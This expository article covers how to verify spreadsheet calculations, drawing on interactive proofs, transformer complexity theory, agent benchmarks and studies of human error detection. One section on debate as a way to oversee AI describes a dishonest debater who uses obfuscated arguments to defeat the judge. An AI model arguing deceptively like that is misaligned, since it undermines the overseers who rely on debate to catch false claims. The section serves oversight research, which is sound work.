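When there is only one party, and so no disagreement to trace, a verifier can use an interactive proof, in which it asks a single untrusted prover a series of random questions. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives such a proof for circuits, first presented in 2008. For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and depth d, the verifier's running time is n times a polynomial in d and log S. A correct prover always convinces the verifier. The verifier accepts a false claim at most half the time, however much computing power the prover has, and 20 repetitions reduce that chance to about one in a million.

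The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about the sum of many values to a claim about a single value. Suppose a grid has 3 and 5 in column 0, and 2 and 8 in column 1. If x is the column number and y is the row number, both starting from 0, the polynomial 3 − x + 2y + 4xy gives all four values, and also gives values for positions outside the grid.

The prover claims that the four values add up to 18:

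1. The prover sends 8 + 2x as the formula for the total of column x. The verifier checks that columns 0 and 1 add up to 8 + 10 = 18.
2. The verifier picks a random column, say 7, whose total should be 22. The prover sends −4 + 30y as the formula for its entries, and the verifier checks that rows 0 and 1 add up to −4 + 26 = 22.
3. The verifier picks a random row, say 5, where the formula gives 146. The claim about the sum is now a claim that the polynomial equals 146 at column 7, row 5.

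If the prover claims a total of 19 instead, its formula for the columns has to be false. The formula might be 9 + x, which gives 9 and 10 and agrees with the true formula, 8 + 2x, only at column 1. If the verifier picks a column at random from a million, the prover almost certainly has to defend another false claim, such as that column 7 adds up to 16.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this protocol to work back from a circuit's output to its inputs, one layer at a time. They write each value of one layer's polynomial as a weighted sum over pairs of gates in the layer before it. This lets the protocol reduce a claim about the polynomial's value at one point to a claim about the previous layer's polynomial at two points, and a further exchange reduces those two points to one. At the input layer, the verifier can compute the remaining value itself.

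Depth matters again because each layer needs its own exchange. A workbook with four layers takes four exchanges, and a Rule 110 grid with 1,000 rows takes at least 1,000. Local checks would need only one round for either, but with the layered exchanges the verifier doesn't have to read the intermediate values.

The verifier also needs a description of which cells refer to which. If a user created the workbook by filling formulas down, a short description of the pattern is enough. For an irregular workbook, the verifier has to read every formula, which Goldwasser and colleagues say takes as much work as doing the calculation. The verifier can do this before the inputs are known and keep only a short summary, but it can safely use each summary for only one proof.

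### Debate between AI systems

Researchers have proposed similar methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check in full. "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decide between them.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge of a debate has to read. In one protocol, a debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate in a circuit. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts her values or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its value and its two input values, then checks only that gate. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 for a million gates.

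In another of their protocols, the debaters walk from the output back to an input, taking turns to choose which wire to follow, and Alice doesn't have to list all the values. The judge reads every choice, which takes at most one bit more than the circuit's depth. For a million gates with a depth of 1,000, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits instead of 23. The walk can take slightly fewer than 23 bits when the circuit is as shallow as possible. A million gates that all lead to one output need a depth of at least 20, and at that depth the judge reads 21 bits.

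Debate reduces the judge's work but not the critic's. Bob may have to make all one million local checks to find a fault, although he can make them in parallel. If there is a fault, he will always find one, because he can see all of Alice's values and each check is easy.

Arguments about harder questions don't always have this property. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) consider a large number, the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so one of the claims about the ranges must be false, but neither debater can feasibly find out which. This is called an obfuscated argument.

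In their solution, the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one. The first debater then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. An honest debater can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, in which a small chance of error in each claim causes only a small chance of error in the conclusion. They corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding a mistake in the main theorem.

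A majority of many studies is stable. If two thirds of the studies support a drug, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most four times the chance that any one study is wrong. The claim that a workbook is correct is much less stable, because a single wrong cell makes it false. With 758 cells, it can be up to 758 times as likely to be wrong as any single cell. Workbooks are therefore better suited to Alice's full list of values, where the fault is easy to find.

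These results assume that the judge makes the final check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption and states its guarantees in terms of how often a person gets a check wrong. If a person gets one check in 100 wrong, a debate that ends in a single check is decided wrongly 1% of the time. The same person checking 758 cells alone would make seven or eight mistakes.

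Experiments with debates in ordinary language have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, though success in all four fell as the supervised system grew stronger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the main finding in its title on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Its concern is judges who rely on their prior beliefs, but a judge who only has to add 5 to 120 has less need of such beliefs.

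### Consistent values from a wrong model

Even a complete set of local checks tests only whether the values follow from the inputs and the formulas in the file. A total whose formula leaves out the last row passes if its stored value is the sum of the other rows. Refereed disputes and debates over the values have the same limit when both sides start from the same formulas.

Typing a number over a formula also removes its check. Suppose a user replaces =B1+5 in C1 with the number 130. The five cells now contain 100, 120, 130, 115 and 14,950, the same values as when the faulty program changed C1 and updated D1. But C1 is now an input cell with no local check, and the three remaining formulas pass theirs. The AI agents in MBABench that entered calculated values instead of formulas left very little for local checks to test.

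A checker needs evidence from outside the stored values to notice the missing formula. For example, an earlier version of the file might still contain =B1+5, or C1 might be the only number in a column of copied formulas.

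## What can a language model check, with and without working steps?

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a list of tokens, each a word or part of a word. A transformer passes the whole list through a fixed stack of layers and then outputs one new token. In each layer, every position in the list collects information from other positions, which is called attention, and then processes it. All positions do this at the same time, but each can use only what the layer below produced. A longer workbook therefore makes every layer wider but adds no layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps in one pass through L layers.

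Suppose a model reads the five-cell workbook with B1, C1, C2 and D1 left blank, and has to say without working steps whether D1 is 14,375. Its early layers can compute B1, later layers can compute C1 and C2 in parallel, and layers after those can compute D1. In a column of 10,000 dependent cells, the model would run out of layers unless it found a shortcut, such as combining rows in pairs.

### One pass stays within TC0

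Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a TC0 circuit can reproduce a single pass of a transformer. They assume that the number of layers is fixed, that every number inside the model has at most a constant multiple of log n bits for an input of n tokens, and that the processing at each position needs only logarithmic memory. Attention is a weighted average over positions, so it relies on multiplication, long sums and division, all of which are in TC0. Stacking a fixed number of layers multiplies the circuit's depth by a constant. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthened the theorem by showing that a simpler procedure can construct the circuits.

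Transformers are practical to train at a huge scale because so much of their work runs in parallel, but this parallelism also keeps their calculations shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

The result depends on how precise the model's numbers are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition, which is closer to how real hardware works. Under these assumptions, a single pass stays within AC0, so it can't count on long enough inputs. Their example is Llama 2, whose 16-bit number format has nothing between 256 and 258. The model therefore can't give exactly equal weight to 257 tokens, which it would need to do to average a column of that length directly.

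### What one pass can check

The theorem sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a transformer can do everything in TC0. But Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that reads a constant-depth circuit and its inputs from the prompt and evaluates the circuit.

If the prompt includes all the stored values, one pass is therefore enough in principle for all the local checks. At each computed cell's position, the model gathers the stored values that the cell refers to, applies the formula and compares the result with the cell's own stored value. At the last position, it checks whether any cell had a mismatch. Depth and reuse don't make this harder. One pass can also confirm a final value without the intermediate ones if depth stays constant as the workbook grows, since evaluating such workbooks is in TC0.

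When deep workbooks have missing values, a transformer cannot confirm the final value of every tree-shaped workbook in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1. It cannot do so for every workbook that reuses results unless TC0 equals P. These limits do not apply to every possible language model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that a model combining attention with recurrent layers can evaluate Boolean formulas if the prompt contains enough blank tokens. Unless TC0 equals NC1, neither a transformer nor a recurrent network of this kind can do so alone, even with polynomially many blank tokens.

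When a model has to produce every value, asking for the total before the working makes the task harder. If the model writes B1, C1, C2 and D1 in that order, it can compute each value by applying one formula to numbers already in the text. If it has to write the total, D1, first, it must work out the other three values in the same pass.

### From growing workbooks to a single workbook

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limit applies to large enough inputs and that a transformer may solve small cases easily. For any number of layers d, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs a transformer that can tell whether one node leads to another in any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. With 60 layers, that is about a million nodes, so the "small" cases can be quite large. No known TC0 method solves this problem at every size.

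Merrill and colleagues note that developers often train current models on texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. The base-2 logarithm of these lengths is 16 to 20, less than the number of layers in a 60-layer model. The TC0 theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that evaluates every nested formula that fits in its context window. However, a construction only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them, so a model can fail on a workbook that is well within its theoretical limits.

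A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how often a model fails. Suppose each row of a column rearranges the numbers 1 to 5 in a way that depends on an input, as in Barrington's theorem, but some rows reset the value to 1. Without resets, computing the column is as hard as any problem in NC1. If each row has a 50% chance of being a reset, only the rows since the last reset matter, and the chance that the last 20 rows contain no reset is about one in a million. A method that reads only those 20 rows would almost always be right.

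He and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks where every shallow circuit fails on some inputs from tasks where no such circuit does better than guessing. One task of the second kind is combining a random list of permutations from the group A₅, which contains 60 of the 120 ways to rearrange five items. If TC0 differs from NC1, no constant-depth circuit beats the guessing rate of one in 60 by more than a negligible amount once the list is long enough.

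A small change in the number of cells can also make an easy task hard. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which the model is given instructions to enter values ("Enter 8 in cell A1") or copy one cell into another, and must then give the final contents. Three copies through a scratch cell can swap two values. A TC0 circuit can track any number of swaps among four cells, but with five cells the problem is NC1-complete.

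Assigning a complexity class to an ordinary benchmark is risky because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions that doesn't grow, so complexity theory doesn't apply to it directly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) classes two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC, as TC0 tasks and reports 68% to 95% accuracy with answers of at most 32 tokens. The paper acknowledges that writing 32 tokens takes 32 passes through the model instead of one.

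### Written working steps

A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it in later passes. Researchers call these working steps a chain of thought. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer with working steps can solve certain P-complete problems. Li and colleagues gave a simpler and more general construction that evaluates a circuit of T gates in T steps. At each step, attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the model computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token.

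For the five-cell workbook, the model would write 120, 125, 115 and 14,375. Later cells can use each written value as if somebody had typed it in, so depth no longer accumulates. The finished chain is a full set of stored values, and each step takes about as much work as one local check.

Li and colleagues allow a different model for each input length, with the circuit's wiring built into the model. Their result that one step per gate is enough therefore applies to a fixed workbook whose inputs change. If the model has to read an unfamiliar workbook from the prompt, their theorem still guarantees that a polynomial number of steps is enough, because circuit evaluation is in P, but it doesn't guarantee that one step per cell is enough.

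About log n working steps add little, because the model remains within AC0 or TC0, depending on its precision. If each step writes one bit, 20 steps can produce only about a million chains. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which each bit is what the model would write after the preceding bits. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), three groups, including Merrill and Sabharwal, proved that a number of steps proportional to n is enough to solve an NC1-complete problem.

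Writing every value also takes space. At ten tokens per value, 100,000 cells take a million tokens. Packing several results into one token may not solve this. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested models that stored intermediate results in special tokens instead of text. This worked for numbers of one or two digits, but accuracy fell to nearly zero for larger ones.

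### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Blank tokens give a model more positions to work in, like scratch columns it can fill all at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof assumes logarithmic precision and a simplified form of attention that uses only the best-matching tokens. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that ordinary attention gives the same classes of problems, and that precision and the number of layers matter most. With fixed precision, the class is AC0.

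Blank tokens add width but no depth. A model can add depth by looping, which means running the same block of layers repeatedly. If the number of repeats grows like log n, a model with blank tokens can evaluate every Boolean formula and every tree of 0s and 1s spread over cells in any order. If it grows as a power of log n, the model can solve every problem in NC. Even then, it can't evaluate every deep workbook that reuses results unless NC equals P.

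*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares looping with written steps on any network of small calculations. The number of written steps grows with the number of cells, while the number of loops grows with the network's depth, because each loop can compute a whole layer. A Rule 110 grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would take on the order of a million written steps or 1,000 loops. Xu and Sato assume logarithmic precision and formulas that a small neural network can approximate, and they allow a different model for each input length. The looped model's size must also grow in proportion to the number of cells.

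The table gives the theoretical requirements for a fixed workbook pattern that grows, with blank tokens where the model needs them.

| What the model has to confirm | One pass | Repeats of the layers | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stored values | Enough | None | None |
| Final value, constant depth | Enough | None | None |
| Final value, deep tree | Not enough if TC0 ≠ NC1 | About log n | At most about one per cell |
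| Final value, deep with reuse | Not enough if TC0 ≠ P | At most about the depth | At most about one per cell |

### Experiments on depth

Li and colleagues tested circuit evaluation directly by training small transformers on random circuits. They listed each gate as four tokens: its type, the numbers of its two input gates and its own number. The model had to give the value of the last gate. With working steps, it wrote the type, the two input values and the output for every gate. Working steps raised accuracy greatly, especially for models with few layers. Models that received the same intermediate values as training targets, but could not read them back, did worse, so the improvement did not come only from having more to learn from.

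Xu and Sato varied the number of loops and written steps. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The permutation task had 64 items, the connectivity task had size 32, and the arithmetic task used sizes of 32 and 16.

| Loops or written steps | Arithmetic expressions | Combining permutations | Does one node lead to another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 43.7 | 0.8 | 80.8 |
| 4 loops | 99.4 | 0.8 | 95.8 |
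| 6 loops | 99.5 | 100 | 99.0 |
| 8 loops | 99.7 | 100 | 99.0 |
| 8 steps | 47.3 | 0.8 | 81.0 |
| 16 steps | 47.6 | 0.8 | 81.4 |
| 32 steps | 48.2 | 100 | 88.2 |
| 64 steps | 82.5 | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy on permutations jumps from chance level to perfect, whereas accuracy on connectivity starts at about 80%, so depth matters much less for a typical graph than for a typical list of permutations. Xu and Sato trained a separate small model for each task, so these numbers don't predict how a general-purpose chatbot would perform.

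*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) found a similarly sharp limit in a looped model, which needed at least N loops to follow N links in a graph. This limit was inevitable because the model's design lets information cross only one link per loop. On another task, which showed no such sharp limit, a model trained on depths of 1 to 8 stayed above 90% accuracy up to depth 14.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides the best evidence on large models. In its task, several chains of equal length start at the same node, and the model has to name the first node on the chain that leads to a given endpoint. In a workbook, this would mean tracing a result back through a column of copying cells. The models had to answer without writing out any working steps.

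Without written working, a small transformer trained from scratch managed chains of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Models trained on chains of five steps could handle up to eight. These limits are generous, because a model only had to do clearly better than chance for at least one number of chains. With written working, a model solved chains of 20 steps, the longest in the test, after only 20 training updates.

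These limits are far below what the theory allows. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models reached near-perfect accuracy on at least 15 steps in one pass because their training included short chains as well as long ones. The limits therefore seem to come at least partly from how models learn. Most formulas in the Enron and EUSES workbooks are shallower than these limits, but a 360-month loan schedule is far deeper than any chain in these tests. Calculating a value at each step may also be harder than following a link.

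He et al. removed the working steps after models had written them. Small transformers that had combined up to 128 permutations perfectly dropped to chance accuracy. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the working steps did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as deleting the steps. This fits the theory, since stored values are just as easy to check in any order. But the working steps on such problems often state the final answer, so a model may only have to find and copy it.

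None of these experiments isolates the effect of reuse. The training task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* fixes the depth of a network and lets several results depend on the same one, but each result is a sum modulo 2, so evaluating these networks is in NC however much they reuse results. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to a workbook. Its models compute every node in a random network using arithmetic modulo 23, and an answer counts only if every node is right. It varies the number of nodes, which can change both depth and reuse. To measure the effect of reuse, researchers would have to compare networks of equal size and depth but different amounts of reuse, such as a bank statement and a loan schedule.

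### When the model can run a spreadsheet engine

An agent is a language model that can use other programs. If it can run a spreadsheet engine, it can recalculate a chain of 200,000 cells with one short command instead of evaluating them itself, then use a script to compare the results with the stored values. Depth and reuse then affect the engine's running time but no longer limit how accurately the agent can evaluate the workbook. The agent still has to judge whether the formulas describe the right calculation.

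Agents in *SpreadsheetBench 2* made many mistakes, although they could run commands, inspect formulas and calculated values, and take up to 50 turns. The debugging tasks averaged 21 sheets, and the instructions didn't include the location or type of the errors. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 50% of the affected cells on average but got every cell right in only 12% of the tasks. Newer models may do better.

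The scores varied widely by type of error. The figures below are the average shares of affected cells that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected.

| Type of error | Cells corrected |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 86.6% |
| Relative reference in place of a fixed one, or the reverse | 56.5% |
| Double counting | 40.3% |
| Number typed into a formula or over it | 39.5% |
| Formula that returns an error value, such as #REF! | 18.4% |

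Error values are the easiest of these to see, yet agents did worst on them. According to the benchmark, this is because they often come from invalid references or complicated dependencies between sheets. An error value spreads to the cells that depend on it, so an agent has to trace it back to its source. In double counting, an amount reaches a total along two paths in the dependency graph. A script can find every such pair of paths, but many correct workbooks, including the loan schedule, also contain them.

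On financial modelling tasks, the same model got 90% of the cells right on average and completed 34% of the tasks without a mistake. The average task required changes to 1,164 cells, so if the errors had been independent, the model would almost never have completed a task without a mistake. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in some tasks. One wrong cell that feeds many others would have this effect, and so would a misunderstood instruction. Scores by depth or reuse might help to tell these explanations apart, but the benchmark doesn't report them.

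In one failed task, the model had to fill in the missing cells of a bank's workbook. It wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but the references pointed to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were right. A spreadsheet engine would evaluate these formulas without errors, and every local check would pass. The benchmark attributes most of this model's failures to inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change.

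*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that analyse data over many turns. Depending on the model, 52% to 69% of the failures came from losing track of earlier work or building on earlier mistakes. In the largest group, the turn was correct in itself but used a wrong intermediate result, as when D1 correctly multiplies a wrong value in C1.

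## Do long chains and reused cells make people miss errors?

A person making a local check has to find the cells that a formula refers to, which may be further down the sheet or on another sheet. Researchers have good evidence that people find tracing long chains tedious, but much less evidence that it makes them miss errors.

### Long chains as a warning sign

A code smell is a feature of code that suggests a deeper problem. Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2015), in *Detecting and refactoring code smells in spreadsheet formulas*, define five smells for spreadsheet formulas, including the long calculation chain. By this they mean a path through the dependency graph, not the list in which Excel saves its order of calculation. For each formula, they measure the longest path of cells that somebody would have to look up to work out its value.

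To decide what counts as long, they ranked 55,736 distinct formulas from the EUSES corpus by this measure and took the values at three percentiles. The last column covers the 1,711 workbooks that contain formulas.

| Risk level | Percentile | Threshold in steps | Workbooks with a chain above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70th | 4 | 9.0% |
| Moderate | 80th | 5 | 7.9% |
| High | 90th | 7 | 3.3% |

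The thresholds measure how unusual a chain is, not how likely it is to contain an error. They also depend on the software, since Jansen found an upper quartile of only 2 in the same collection.

Hermans and colleagues then interviewed ten employees of Robeco, a Dutch asset management company, about large workbooks they often used. Five of the workbooks had long chains. Two owners, whose chains had 10 and 17 steps, agreed that some restructuring would make the chains easier to read. The other three thought their calculations needed every step. All five found a chain easier to follow when its cells were in the same row or column. The interviews were about readability, and the long-chain sign did not reveal any faults.

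*On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information* (2018) acknowledges that substantive evidence linking such signs to faults is still lacking. Long chains can be a side effect of good design. The modelling company F1F9 rebuilt 54 financial workbooks that its clients considered problematic. Its rules call for keeping formulas short and doing each calculation only once, then linking to the result wherever it is needed again. The median number of formulas per workbook flagged for duplicating part of another formula fell from 296 to 21.5. The median number flagged for long chains rose slightly, from 412 to 444.5, although the worst workbooks improved.

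### What the experiments tested

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to find them. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three and reached 83%, but only by pooling what the members had already found. If every error had been equally easy to spot and the three members had worked independently, their pooled lists would have contained 95% of the errors. Some errors must therefore have been hard for nearly everyone, and Panko found that certain types were especially difficult.

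In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet, also with eight planted errors, in one of five formats. The students missed about half the errors, and nobody found all eight. Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001) studied how practice and the characteristics of the errors affect detection. None of these experiments appears to have compared long chains with short ones.

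There is some evidence that people make more errors when formulas refer to distant cells. Panko (1996) reports in *Hitting the Wall* that students in two studies by Janvrin and Morrison made errors in 6.6% to 16.8% of the formulas that linked to other worksheets. In his own earlier experiment, business students got 2.0% to 5.5% of cells wrong, depending on their training and on whether they worked in teams. The tasks were different, so the links may not explain the whole gap. These rates also describe how often people make errors, not how often they overlook them.

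Jansen and Hermans (2017), in *The Effect of Delocalized Plans on Spreadsheet Comprehension*, came closer to testing the effect of tracing. They gave each of 107 spreadsheet users one of two versions of a workbook that calculates funding for Dutch schools. The compact version kept formulas close to the cells they referred to, while the other spread those cells over several sheets. The table gives average scores out of ten and average mouse clicks for three of the nine questions.

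| Task | Score, compact | Score, spread out | Clicks, compact | Clicks, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the cells that a change would affect | 6.8 | 5.9 | 39 | 87 |
| Find and correct an error | 7.9 | 8.5 | 75 | 69 |
| Change a calculation | 5.4 | 6.8 | 65 | 19 |

Tracing every affected cell took more than twice as many clicks in the spread-out version. The two versions did not differ significantly on the error task, but participants already knew which part of the workbook contained the error and could find it by reading the formula, without tracing anything.

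People were better at changing a calculation in the spread-out version, probably because they had to edit only one cell instead of several in the compact one. A follow-up with 14 finance employees gave the same result. Jansen and Hermans conclude that for this kind of task a long formula with a short chain is easier than short formulas in a long chain. This is the best experimental evidence that chain length matters to people, but participants were changing a workbook rather than looking for mistakes, and the number of cells to edit varied along with chain length.

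### How errors accumulate

Long chains can also matter simply because they contain more cells that might be wrong. If each of the n cells behind a result is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Panko credits this formula to Lorge and Solomon (1955). The first two rows of the table use the median and upper quartile for formulas in the Enron corpus.

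| Cells behind the result | e = 1% | e = 2% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 18 | 16.5% | 30.5% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 99.4% |

At an error rate of 1% per cell, Panko's formula gives a 10% probability of at least one error in ten cells and 18% in twenty, and it takes 299 cells to reach 95%. Yet he writes that ten or twenty cells are enough to bring the probability very close to 100%.

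The formula fits his experiment quite well. He asked 72 students to each build a spreadsheet for a bid to construct a wall. His model solution used 25 cells. The students made 30 errors, a rate of 1.7% per cell. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 35% of the spreadsheets would contain at least one error, and 38% did.

The formula does not include the chain's length. A cell that adds 18 typed-in numbers with one SUM has the same 16.5% risk as a cell at the end of a chain with 18 cells behind it. The formula gives the chance that a result is exposed to an error, not the chance that it is wrong, because it also counts errors that don't change the result, such as one in a branch that an IF does not select.

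Review lowers the error rate per cell, e. If a reviewer catches 63% of the errors, as Panko's students did, an e of 1% falls to 0.37%, and the risk of at least one error in 18 cells falls from 16.5% to about 6.5%. Builders who review their own work may do much worse. Of 19 students who tried to correct their faulty wall spreadsheets, only three succeeded. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* warns against applying laboratory error rates uncritically to working spreadsheets, and notes that most people in such studies had no training in finding errors.

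### Copied formulas fail together

The accumulation formula assumes independent errors, but a user who fills a faulty formula down 1,000 rows makes only one mistake. The number of distinct formulas is therefore usually a better choice for n than the number of computed cells. In a calculation of this kind by Pryor, quoted in The Register (2006), a spreadsheet with 150 to 350 distinct formulas has a 78% to 97% chance of containing an error if 1% of distinct formulas are wrong.

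Most workbooks are much smaller than that. The median Enron workbook has 128 formulas, and the median number of distinct formulas is only 14. At a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 72% if n is 128, but 13% if n is 14.

A program can recognise copied formulas by rewriting each reference as a distance from the formula's own cell. In this notation, called R1C1, =MIN(A2:D2) in cell E2 becomes =MIN(RC[-4]:RC[-1]), where the range runs from four columns to the left of the cell to one column to the left. Every copy in column E then has the same text. One Robeco workbook had 17,930 formulas, of which only 117 were distinct.

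A reviewer can use the same shortcut on a chain. In a column of 1,000 running totals, the reviewer checks the first total, reads the shared formula once and confirms that the other rows are true copies. If each row adds the right payment to the total above, the whole column is right. The 2018 refinement of the long-chain sign counts groups of copied formulas instead of cells. On the EUSES corpus, this reduced the average chain length from 24.5 cells to 2.1 groups, and the number of high-risk warnings from 84,031 to 4,879. In one file, a column numbered the students in a class, with each number calculated from the one above. The old method flagged 99 cells in that column, and the new method flagged none of them.

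The shortcut fails if the reviewer looks only at the first row. Suppose D2 contains =C2\*H1, where H1 is a tax multiplier. Because H1 has no dollar signs, the copy in D3 becomes =C3\*H2, which multiplies by an empty cell and gives 0. This one mistake in one distinct formula makes every row below D2 wrong, even though D2 itself is right. The mistake is easier to see in R1C1 notation, where the formula refers to "one row up and four columns to the right" instead of a fixed cell.

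It also fails if somebody has altered one of the copies. The only two actual faults in the Robeco study were formulas that differed from the others in their column. Hermans and colleagues found both through the sign for duplicated formulas. Excel's warning caught just one, because it compares only adjacent cells.

Typed-in values are usually not copies of one another, so each one still counts separately. In the wall experiment, though, the 864 cells with typed-in numbers had no uncorrected typing errors. More than half of the 30 errors were omissions, which are hard to find by tracing references because no reference leads to a missing item.

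### Reused cells

The most common omission in that experiment also shows how reuse spreads an error. The students had to price a brick wall and a lava rock wall, each built by a crew of two, and eleven of them forgot the second worker. In Panko's model solution, both bids use the same labour cost of $576. Forgetting one worker halves it to $288, which lowers the brick bid from $1,373 to $998 and the lava bid from $1,685 to $1,310. The bids still differ by $312, so comparing them would not expose the mistake. But a reviewer who finds it can fix both bids with a single correction to the labour cost.

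Suppose ten reports need the same subtotal, which takes 20 cells to work out, and each cell has a 1% chance of being wrong. The reports can either share one calculation or each use a separately built one.

| | One shared calculation | Ten separate calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Cells to review | 20 | 200 |
| Average number of exposed reports | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chance that at least one report is exposed | 18% | 87% |
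| Chance that all ten are exposed | 18% | Almost zero |

Reuse doesn't change the average number of exposed reports, but it puts all the errors in the same place and leaves a tenth as much to review. The one advantage of separate calculations is that a disagreement between them reveals a fault. Ten pasted copies would lack this advantage because they would all contain the same fault.

Reuse can also make a chain harder to shorten. Hermans and colleagues looked for steps that a user could merge into the next formula, counting only steps that no other chain used. Merging was possible for only 7 of the 30 formulas with long chains in the Robeco workbooks. Merging a reused step would require copying its calculation into every formula that refers to it, a small case of unfolding.

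### Tracing effort and complexity classes

The experiments measured clicks, minutes and correct answers, which depend heavily on where the cells are. Moving a formula to another sheet can double the number of clicks, even though the dependency graph stays the same. None of this research measures anything like the difference between NC1 and P, and the thresholds of 4 to 7 steps are for chains that a computer evaluates almost instantly.

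A spreadsheet that is harder to evaluate in theory can be easier to review. Predicting the Rule 110 grid is P-complete, but a reviewer can read its one formula once and have a program confirm that the other cells contain copies of it. Evaluating a tree of 0s and 1s is in L, but if its 500 formulas are all different, the reviewer has to read every one.
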